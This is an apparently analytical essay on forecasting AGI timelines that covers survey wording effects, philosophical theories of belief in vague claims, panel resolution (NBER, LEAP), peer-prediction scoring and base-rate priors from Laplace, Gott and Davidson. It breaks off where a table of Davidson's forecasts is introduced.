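Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, and according to Portfolio, they still did not know as of the latest survey. A better experiment would ask one group about HLMI after the questions about single jobs that usually precede FAOL, and another group about FAOL without those questions. If the dates moved closer together, the earlier questions would be the cause. If not, interviewers could ask people what they had imagined.

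### Reading expert forecasts with this in mind

Part of the spread between experts' dates therefore comes from wording and carries no information about AI. Wording does not explain all of it, because even among people who answered the same HLMI question in the same format, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance ran from 7 to 50 years. But changing the format doubled the median, and changing "tasks" to "occupations" added 50 years to it. When two polls of researchers disagree by twenty years, it makes sense to compare their questions first.

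Changes over time are safer to interpret, as long as the question stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and a significance test on the people who named a year showed that chance was a very unlikely explanation. Any bias from the wording was probably present in both years, so the shift suggests that researchers became more optimistic about the pace of progress, even if the year 2047 deserves little trust.

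Adamczewski finds that the HLMI date has received far more coverage than the FAOL date, and so prefers to combine the two into one curve, which reaches 50% in 2073. Someone who reads only that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 can't know that a random selection of the same researchers said 2098 when asked about jobs.

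## Giving a probability to an event without a sharp boundary

Adamczewski merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one curve, giving a single probability to an event that the survey described in two ways. Anyone who puts a credence on "AGI by 2035" does something similar. A credence is harder to understand when the claim might turn out neither plainly true nor plainly false, as would happen if 2035 brought a borderline case of AGI.

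### Borderline cases and sharpenings

Some cases are hard to classify only because people lack information, as when a doctor with broken scales may not know whether a patient is obese. Philosophers call this a relative borderline case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because the question is clear and only the means of answering it are inadequate. The borderline cases of a vague event are absolute, meaning that more information would not settle them. In 1902, Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this to the speaker's habits of language, which left the matter undecided.

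Absolute borderline cases tend to involve unfamiliar things, because people don't work out criteria until they need them. An AI that does some human work superbly but can't do other human work at all is unfamiliar in this way. Somebody could announce a rule for such cases, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, stipulating a meaning changes the topic to a different one that sounds the same.

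Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes vagueness as "deficiency of meaning". Under supervaluationism, the way people use a word limits where its boundary could be but doesn't fix it, so several precise boundaries, called sharpenings, remain acceptable. A claim is determinately true if it is true on every acceptable sharpening, determinately false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. No acceptable sharpening of "AGI" includes one system and excludes another that is better at everything. "This system either is AGI or isn't" is true on every acceptable sharpening, even when "this system is AGI" is true on some and false on others.

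Suppose that in 2035 an AI can do any remote job but can't wire a plug, and everyone knows exactly what it can do. Suppose also that ten precise definitions of "AGI" fit common usage equally well, of which seven require only remote work and three require every task, including physical ones. How strongly should someone believe that this AI is AGI?

### Theories of belief in a borderline claim

An epistemicist could answer 0.7. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the epistemicists' view that words like "bald" have sharp boundaries, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. If each of the ten boundaries is equally likely to be the real one, the AI has a 0.7 chance of falling inside it.

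Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, has a simple argument for this view. The AI either is AGI or it isn't, and either way there is a fact about whether it is, even if nobody can ever discover it.

Andrew Bacon also allows ordinary credences in vague claims, but he doesn't base them on speakers' ignorance of how their words work. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, illustrates the reasoning with Harry, who has exactly 30,000 hairs and is borderline bald. Someone who knows the number can still reasonably be unsure whether Harry is bald, and being unsure means having a credence between 0 and 1. But Bacon (2018), in *Vagueness and Uncertainty*, adds a condition he calls Rational Supervenience, which requires rational people who agree on all the precise facts to give the vague claim the same credence. If two observers agreed on those facts but one gave our AI 0.7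 and the other gave it 0.5, at least one of them would be irrational or would not fully grasp the concept, which is hard to accept for a concept as unsettled as AGI.

Bacon also holds that once people know all the precise facts, it is irrational for them to still care about the vague one for its own sake. For example, an employer who knew everything the AI could do would have no further reason to wonder whether it was AGI. Spencer objects to this as a general rule because it can be rational, he argues, to care about truth for its own sake even if truth is vague. But Bacon's claim seems right for most people who ask about AGI.

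In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Hartry Field (2000) gives probability 0 both to the claim that the AI is AGI and to the claim that it is not. For Field, the degree of belief in a claim is the probability that it is determinately true. Everyone knows that neither claim is determinately true, so both get 0, though "it is AGI or it isn't" still gets 1. The amount by which the sum of the two degrees of belief falls short of 1 measures how strongly a person believes that the question has no answer.

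Field accepts Williamson's first step but not the move from "it is AGI" to "it is a determinate fact that it is AGI". He thinks some details of a black hole's interior may be real even though nobody could ever learn them, but he finds the epistemicists' hidden facts, such as whether a moderately well-off man is rich, "beyond belief".

Schiffer (2003) thinks the mistake is to use one kind of belief for both situations. He separates standard partial belief, which follows the laws of probability, from vagueness-related partial belief, which does not. Someone who knows that our AI is borderline would have no standard belief either way, but might have a vagueness-related belief of 0.7 that it is AGI and 0.3 that it isn't. MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* illustrates the difference with two coins. The chance that one fair coin lands heads and another lands tails is 0.5 × 0.5,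 or 0.25. But if one coin is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, and someone half-believes each description, it seems reasonable to half-believe that both are true.

However, Schiffer's rules for vague belief can give absurd results. MacFarlane imagines two borderline tall men, and someone who believes to degree 0.5 that the taller one is tall and to degree 0.4 that the shorter one is. The rules give 0.4 to "both are tall", but also 0.4 to "the shorter man is tall and the taller man isn't", which can't be true. In another of MacFarlane's examples, which mixes vagueness with ordinary uncertainty as AGI forecasts do, the degrees of belief should total 1 but come to 0.97.

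Dorothy Edgington avoids the absurd result by assigning claims "verities", degrees of closeness to clear truth that combine like probabilities. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains that the verity of "A and B" is the verity of A multiplied by the verity B would have if people decided to count A as true. Anyone who decided to count the shorter man as tall would have to count the taller one as tall too, so the claim that only the shorter man is tall gets 0. The claim that our AI is AGI might have a verity of 0.7, which describes how close the AI comes to being a clear case and is not a guess about a hidden fact. Edgington assumes that verities behave like probabilities without saying why, and Decock and Douven (2017) try to justify this by deriving verities from how concepts relate to one another.

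Verities also help with the paradox of the heap. Removing one task from an AI's abilities never seems to stop it being AGI, but removing thousands, one at a time, plainly would. On Edgington's account, each step is slightly less than clearly true, and the shortfalls add up. Keefe objects that people find the general rule that one task never makes the difference just as convincing as the individual steps, even though the rule's verity is 0.

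### Choosing when the answer is indeterminate

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, assigns a separate credence on each sharpening and doesn't combine them into an overall figure. Someone who knows all about our AI has a credence of 1 that it is AGI on seven sharpenings and 0 on the other three. Williams then asks how such a person should act.

His example is Alpha, a man who cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone named Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha an investment that would make Omega rich, but Alpha would have to give up a last party. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for Alpha.

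| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the Cabinet had a 50% chance of killing Alpha, he could average the outcomes. Investing would average 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. Williams does not average over indeterminacy. Under his rule Caprice, Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening, so either choice is allowed. Under a stricter rule, Randomize, he chooses at random, and the probability of each choice equals the share of sharpenings on which it is best. Under Randomize, a minister deciding whether a law on AGI covers our AI would apply it in full with 70% probability and otherwise not at all.

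Random choices can conflict over time. The minister might hire inspectors on Monday because the AI is AGI, then exempt its maker on Tuesday because it isn't. Williams considers two remedies. People could keep track of their earlier choices and make later ones consistent with them, or they could actually make up their minds when forced to act, even though the judgment is arbitrary.

### Weighting the sharpenings

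A forecaster in 2026 also does not know what AI will be able to do in 2035. Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do any remote job by then, and a 20% chance that machines will be able to do every task. The 60% includes the 20%, because machines that can do every task can also do remote jobs. The forecaster therefore gives a 20% chance to a clear case of AGI, 40% to a borderline case, and 40% to clearly no AGI. If a borderline case counts as 0.7 of an arrival, the total is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.48.

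The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of sharpenings. Give each sharpening d a weight w(d), so that the weights add up to 1. In any possible future, the degree to which the event has happened by year t is the total weight of the sharpenings that the future satisfies by then. The forecaster averages that degree over all the futures, according to how probable each one is. Each sharpening adds its weight in exactly those futures that satisfy it, so the average is

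P(by t) = sum of w(d) × P(event d by t).

In the example, 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 again gives 0.48. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith defends the general form of this idea, quoted in Keefe's *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) as "degree of belief is expected truth-value".

Not every theory supports the rule. This is what each one makes of the same forecast:

| Theory | Answer for "AGI by 2035" |
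|---|---|
| Epistemicists and Bacon | Credence of 0.48 |
| Edgington | Expected closeness to clear truth of 0.48 |
| Schiffer | Standard belief of 0.2, plus vague belief of 0.28 |
| Field | Belief of 0.2, and belief of 0.4 in "no AGI by 2035" |
| Williams | 0.6 on seven sharpenings and 0.2 on three |

The weights matter only when the sharpenings have different probabilities. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between heads and tails. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing hails on either reading, so nobody has to choose between them.

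For AGI, the forecaster has to decide what the weights stand for. They could reflect how speakers use the word, what the person asking needs to know, or how a judge will rule. The weights below are invented, and the probabilities of the two events stay at 60% and 20%.

| What the weights stand for | Weight on remote work | Weight on every task | "AGI by 2035" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers use "AGI" | 0.7 | 0.3 | 48% |
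| What an accounting firm needs to know | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| How a judge who favors robotics tests will rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | 24% |

The forecaster's view of AI is the same in every row. Only the forecast in the last row is about an event that people will be able to observe, the judge's ruling.

The rule also assumes that the weights do not depend on how the future turns out. For AGI they might, because people may raise their standard for AGI once AI can do remote work. If speakers' weight on the remote-work sharpenings fell from 0.7 to 0.4 in the borderline futures, the probability would be 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 36% instead of 48%.

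### When the average fits nothing

Suppose a forecaster is almost sure that AI will master remote work in about 2032 and physical work in about 2060, and gives these two sharpenings of the event equal weight. The average date is 2046, when the forecaster expects neither event. A government that timed its retraining programs for 2046 would be 14 years late for office workers and 14 years early for electricians. Adamczewski's estimate of 2073 has the same weakness because it falls 26 years after the survey's date for HLMI and 43 years before its date for FAOL.

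The whole weighted curve is less misleading than the average date, because it rises around 2032 and again around 2060. But it stays near 50% for most of the years between, and a reader would probably take that as doubt about what AI will be able to do, when the forecaster has almost none. In 2040, with remote work already automated, better evidence about AI would barely change the probability of "AGI by 2045", because the remaining doubt is about what "AGI" means. Forecasters who use the rule should therefore give the probability for each sharpening along with the total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

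### Ord's cloud

In the Forethought essay, Toby Ord defends using the term AGI despite its vagueness by comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say when they entered the cloud, but they were right to bring ropes for it and cameras for the view from above, which represents superintelligence. Ord concludes that such terms are useful for planning from a distance but "markedly less useful when you get close to them".

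The weighting rule supports this when the sharpenings are close together. If two fall five years apart and the forecaster's 80% interval is sixty years wide, choosing between them usually moves the probability for a given year by only a few points. But if the easier one is due next year, the same choice could move next year's probability from 80% to 5%.

But the comparison to a cloud works less well if the transition is very long. Taken at face value, the 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away and FAOL another 69 years after that, so the transition would last almost three times as long as the wait for it to begin. Someone planning a career would need to know which part of the transition the forecast was about.

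Ord's milestones may have this problem. He wants the threshold to be the point when AI dramatically changes civilization, and gives three examples: when AI could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, when it has made 50% of people permanently unemployable, or when it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. These could come years apart. AI systems doing research in laboratories might double the rate of progress while most people still had jobs. Cheap robots and competent office software might put half of all workers out of a job without being able to take over from humanity.

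These milestones would probably come close together if AI that doubled the rate of progress also greatly sped up AI research, since the missing abilities might then follow within a few years. If computing power or slow experiments held that research back, the gaps could last much longer. Ord's own wordings can also give different dates. His list of examples uses "or", so the threshold arrives with the earliest of the three. The definition behind his 2038 median joins takeover and faster progress with "and", so it requires both. If AI doubled the rate of progress in 2034 but could not take over until 2044, the threshold would arrive in 2034 on the first wording and no earlier than 2044 on the second.

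## Asking people to judge later whether the event has happened

A definition written today can't anticipate every kind of AI that might exist by 2044, however carefully Ord words his threshold. A question writer can leave the hard cases to people who will have seen what happened. In panel resolution, named people vote or deliberate afterward, and their verdict settles the question. The forecaster predicts the verdict instead of the event. Such a question can pass the clarity test even if the event stays vague, because a clairvoyant would know the panel's verdict.

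### Dating recessions after the fact

The best-established example is the committee that dates American recessions for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organization. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* describes a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A downturn has to meet all three criteria (depth, diffusion and duration) to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The committee called the downturn of early 2020 a recession, even though it lasted only two months, because it was so deep and widespread.

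The committee looks at employment, personal income, consumer spending, industrial production and other figures, and has no fixed rule for weighing them. It needs room for judgment because the figures turn at different times. For example, the committee decided that the economy hit bottom in June 2009, although employment kept falling for another eight months. *The business cycle dating process*, by Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for 46 years, describes this difference in timing as the basic problem of dating a business cycle. Journalists often use a simpler rule that anyone can apply, two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, but it would have missed the 2001 recession.

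Judging whether an event has happened takes time. The NBER committee that dates US recessions, for example, waits until it has no doubt about a turning point and the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still lists the 2020 recession as the latest.

| Recession | Months until the committee announced the start | Months until it announced the end |
|---|---|---|
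| January–July 1980 | 5 | 12 |
| July 1981–November 1982 | 6 | 8 |
| July 1990–March 1991 | 9 | 21 |
| March–November 2001 | 8 | 20 |
| December 2007–June 2009 | 12 | 15 |
| February–April 2020 | 4 | 15 |

In 1991 and 2020, the recession was over before the committee announced that it had begun. A question about whether a recession will start in 2027 therefore has to stay open well into 2028. If it closed on the last day of 2027, a recession that began that fall would probably count as a "no".

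NBER's Business Cycle Dating Committee has not changed an announced date since its creation in 1978, and it tries to keep its decisions consistent with earlier ones. NBER published its first business cycle dates in 1929, so a forecaster can study decades of rulings to predict the next one, but a panel on AGI would have no earlier rulings to study when it judged its first case.

### A majority vote on AGI

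The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy experts. It also surveys superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system has to meet two conditions:

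- In every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The standard is how people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. If a majority does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. These years exclude the 20% chance that no majority agrees before 2100, so each group's overall median is later.

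A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top performers are harder to beat than professionals at the 90th percentile, but a system could meet the footnote's definition and still fail at a few whole occupations, and the footnote sets no limit on cost. A system could therefore meet either definition without meeting the other. The post gives the longer definition alongside the results, so 2050 is best read as a date for the longer definition.

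Even with such a detailed definition, LEAP needs a vote, because nobody is going to test a system in every occupation. Panelists would have to judge from partial evidence, and a forecaster has to predict both the AI and the judges. Take the forecaster who gave a 20% chance to a clear case of AGI by 2035, 40% to a borderline case and 40% to clearly no AGI. Suppose this person expects a majority to say yes in 95% of the clear cases, in half of the borderline ones, and in 5% of the futures with clearly no AGI. The probability of a yes vote by 2035 is then

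0.2 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.41.

The 0.5 replaces the weights on different sharpenings. It is an ordinary probability about how people will vote, so a forecaster can use it without choosing a theory of vagueness.

It is hard to predict how judges will decide decades from now. LEAP began in 2025 as a three-year survey, so anyone who answers "2050" has to imagine who would be on the panel by then and what they would expect of AI. People who have lived with capable AI for twenty years may demand more of it. Tying the standard to human performance in 2025 prevents one version of this problem, in which the standard rises because professionals get better by using AI.

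### A share of votes is not a probability

An earlier LEAP question shows how easily people can confuse the share of votes for an outcome with the probability of that outcome. LEAP's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) originally reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would occur.

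Two people can expect the same share of votes and disagree completely about AI. Ana and Ben are invented:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 5% | 50% |
| Share of panelists choosing "rapid" if it is | 42% | 36% |
| Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | 22% | 10% |
| Expected share choosing "rapid" | 23% | 23% |

Ana gives rapid progress a 5% probability. She expects 42% of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 22% to say so if it didn't. Ben gives it a 50% probability but expects more cautious panelists, with 36% saying it happened if it did and 10% if it didn't. Ana's expected share is therefore 0.05 × 42% + 0.95 × 22%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 36% + 0.5 × 10%. Both come to 23%, which is neither person's probability of rapid progress. A forecaster's expected share is sure to match their probability only if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

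In the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, the forum post that reported the problem, the critic compares the question to one about a volcano. Suppose someone asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The real figure will be close to 0% or 100%. A person who thinks an eruption is 51% likely could answer 100%, the most likely figure, or 51%, the average of the possibilities. Few people taking a survey would work out that 51% is the better answer under squared-error scoring and 100% is better under absolute-error scoring.

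The critic raised the issue on November 20, 2025. By December 2, the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the format because LEAP can score predictions of a later vote and so reward people for accuracy. That is an advantage, but nobody can work out the experts' probabilities of rapid progress from their answers. The 2026 question about AGI avoided this problem by asking for the probability that a majority will agree.

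### Rewarding forecasts without a verdict

A reward that depends on a vote in 2050 does little to motivate someone making a forecast today. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes that reward people by comparing their answers with one another's. If the truth will be known soon, Lehmann recommends scoring people against it, because answering honestly is then each person's best strategy whatever others do. In the schemes below, honesty is the best strategy only if other people are honest too.

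In reciprocal scoring, an organizer randomly splits forecasters into groups, collects their probabilities and finds each group's median. Members earn more the closer their group's median is to a reference group's. Since the groups can't consult each other, the organizer hopes that each will do best by following the evidence.

Ezra Karger and colleagues tested a version of this in 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, using ten forecasting tasks. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting what a team of superforecasters had said. That group's forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people who got no reward for accuracy, and about as accurate as those of people scored against the real outcomes. But Lehmann points out that the recruits may have trusted the superforecasters' judgment more than their own, which would have given them a stronger reason to be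 honest than if the two groups had been equally skilled.

The scheme also discourages people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has seen an AI company's unpublished results would lose money by acting on them, because the other group's median won't reflect those results. For a vague event, both groups could do well by settling on the most familiar definition or on a date widely reported in the news.

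Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and how do you think other people will answer? People earn points for predicting the others accurately. They also earn points if their own answer is more common than the group predicted, according to the formula

points = log(actual share / predicted share).

Suppose 30% of a large group say that AGI already exists, but the group's average prediction was that 20% would say so. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20), or about 0.41. If the average prediction for "no" was 80%, each person who said no loses about 0.13.

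This rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. Someone who believes AGI exists will usually expect more yes answers than a doubter would, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people will say yes. A doubter will likewise expect the group to underestimate how many will say no, so each person expects to earn the most by answering honestly.

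The argument assumes a large group whose members started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Lehmann notes that people's starting beliefs often differ widely, and that a group can coordinate on dishonest answers that pay at least as well as honest ones. The method also works only for categorical answers, such as yes or no, so it is better suited to a later vote on whether AGI exists than to a forecast of the date.

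In most tests of the truth serum, researchers did not explain the formula and just told people that they would earn the most by being honest. In one experiment, people asked about a hypothetical donation said they would give away 77% of their earnings. Those who were also given this instruction said 47%, and people who were really donating gave 44%. This is good evidence that the instruction makes people more honest, but weak evidence for the formula. In another experiment, people who saw their running scores but not the instruction also became more accurate, which is somewhat better evidence for the formula.

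Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that uses its own final forecast in place of the truth. It works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier probabilities and reports a new one.
2. After each report, there is a small, fixed chance that the market ends.
3. When it ends, the organizer treats the last probability as the truth and pays earlier forecasters for how much closer to it they moved the market.
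4. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead.

If a forecaster moves the probability from p to q, and the final probability is r, the payment is

r × log(q / p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

A forecaster who moves the market from 30% to 40% earns about 0.07 if it ends at 50% and loses about 0.02 if it ends back at 30%. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports, so that person's probability should reflect more information than any earlier one. Early forecasters might try to mislead the last one, but this stops being profitable if enough people with independent information report in between. The last few forecasters have too few people after them for this to work, so they get a flat fee. If everyone repeats the same number, only those last few are paid, because no one has improved the forecast.

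The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, start with the same beliefs, and each have information that is independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome. AGI forecasters' information is far from independent, because they mostly read the same company announcements and test results. They also keep disagreeing after years of reading one another's arguments, which people with the same starting beliefs should not do. Murphy and colleagues find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts. The model also requires a true outcome. If AI in 2035 is a borderline case of AGI, the final price can only reflect what the traders have come to call it.

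Srinivasan and colleagues name real-world testing as the most important next step. In a 2019 study that Lehmann describes, researchers ran a market on the results of psychology experiments, but settled it at its final prices because the experiments were taking too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results. However, the traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so the study doesn't show how people behave when they know the market will settle at its final prices.

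In an experiment with a related scheme, which paid people for matching one another's reports, players learned over repeated rounds to coordinate on false reports that paid more. People on fixed pay were more truthful. The game made coordination easy, and real forecasters would find it harder. Still, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these schemes for science, policy or business yet.

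### When money depends on the verdict

In 2025 the betting site Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. People had traded more than $200 million on the question. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who decided "no". Photographs showed what he had worn, so the dispute was about the meaning of "suit". Critics also objected that the voters could have bets on the markets they were judging.

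Microsoft and OpenAI had a similar problem with AGI. The programmer Simon Willison traces their agreement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", which is too loose for a contract. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they also depend on prices and competition.

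Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology lasted until AGI, so OpenAI could gain from declaring it early and Microsoft from delaying it. The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would also last until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products ran through 2032 regardless of the verdict, and included models developed after AGI. In the announcement, Microsoft did not say who would be on the panel or what standard it would use.

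The clause lasted six more months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft's license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports this. *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, adds that there is no longer a panel to rule on AGI and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce it.

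Five months later, OpenAI's president said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Under the 2025 agreement, a formal declaration by the company would have gone to the panel, and the revenue sharing would have ended if the panel agreed. Under the new agreement, the payments continue through 2030 whether or not AGI has arrived, unless they reach the cap first.

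## Estimates that assume almost nothing about the process

The methods that assume the least when forecasting AGI's arrival use little more than how long people have been trying to build it without success. They ignore how AI works and how fast it is improving, so forecasters can use them even when nobody understands the process. But the resulting forecast depends heavily on a few choices, such as when to start counting.

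### Laplace's rule

In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is how often it has risen so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. He assumed that before the first trial, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The same assumptions give a forecast for something that has never happened. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the average chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all fail, given that n already have: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success in those m trials is therefore

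m / (n + m + 1).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to AGI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human can, for no more money. He treated each calendar year as a trial and started counting in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next 16 years was 16/81, or 20%. By the end of 2026 there had been 70 failures, so the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Both forecasts end in 2036, so six more years of failure reduce the numerator from 16 to 10 while the denominator stays at 81.

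Under this rule, the hazard rate falls slowly, from 1/72 in 2027 to 1/82 in 2037 if AGI has still not arrived. The median arrival year is 2097.

### Gott's argument from elapsed time

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same numbers without mentioning trials. In *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), he recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He knew little about East-West relations, but he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the wall's life, which gave it a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of that half, the wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. So Gott gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down after 20.

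*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) states the general rule that something has a 1/(1 + Y) chance of lasting at least another Y times its present age. At the end of 2026, the wait for AGI had lasted 70 years. Another ten years is one-seventh of that, so the rule gives a 7/8 chance that the wait lasts at least ten more years, and a 12.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. In general, if an event hasn't happened after n years, Gott's rule gives a chance of m/(n + m) that it happens in the next m years. Laplace's rule approaches this formula as the trials get shorter.

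Gott also uses a 95% version, in which the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. In 1993 he applied it to the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within their intervals. In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports a 94.55% success rate for 313 world leaders. These results are less impressive than they look because the intervals are so wide. The one for *Cats* ran from 100 days to 415 years. The rule's prediction for Gott himself is easier to fault. As Caves points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the rule gave Gott, who was 46 in 1993, a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

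Caves traces the mistake to using the odds for a random arrival even after learning how long something has already lasted. Someone who walks into a 90-minute film at a random moment has a 50% chance of arriving in the first half. But if the film has already been running for 80 minutes, it will last another ten. Once people know the age of something, their forecast has to come from what they already believed about its total duration, excluding durations shorter than that age. Gott's rule follows only from one particular set of beliefs, and Caves would use it only where no time scale is identifiable.

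Gott's rule leaves out clearly useful information, such as the number of clubs competing for a baseball title. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, so the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Caves calculates that the chance would have been 26% if each of 30 clubs were equally likely to win each year. The White Sox won in 2005, though a single win is weak evidence for the higher figure.

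The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is also doubtful for AGI, since people may be asking because AGI seems close. Gott would likewise not use his rule at a wedding, where the guests have come because the marriage is beginning. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing Davidson's work, suggests counting the people interested in the question instead of counting years. If their number grows exponentially, about half of all those who ever ask will do so within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. With a doubling time of seven years, the median person asking would be seven years from AGI. Caves's objection applies here too, because the seven years come from the assumption about who is asking, not from evidence about AI.

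### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is the probability it assigns before any trials have occurred. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Those odds are far too high for an ambitious research project, and a forecaster who starts with them will still be too optimistic after 70 failures.

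He therefore replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which stands for how easy the task looked before anyone tried it. Laplace's starting point is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. Davidson usually keeps the one imaginary success and changes the number of imaginary failures to 1/f − 1. The chance of success within m more trials becomes

m / (n + m + 1/f − 1).

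With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. With f = 1/300, there are 299 imaginary failures, and the 1956 forecaster would have given AGI a 25% chance within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299.

To choose f, Davidson looked at four reference classes, which are groups of past or present cases that resemble AGI in some way. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because it uses this background knowledge but nothing about how AI research is going.

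| Reference class | Argument | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successful efforts took a median of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | History may contain only two | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | A higher figure would predict too many successes per decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
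| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians settle an open one with a chance of about 1 in 170 a year | About 1/170 | Least |

Davidson chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

### The ten years after 2026

The table applies the formula to the years 2027 to 2036. The second column starts the count in 1956. The third starts it in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest and set off the deep-learning boom, so it includes only 14 failures.

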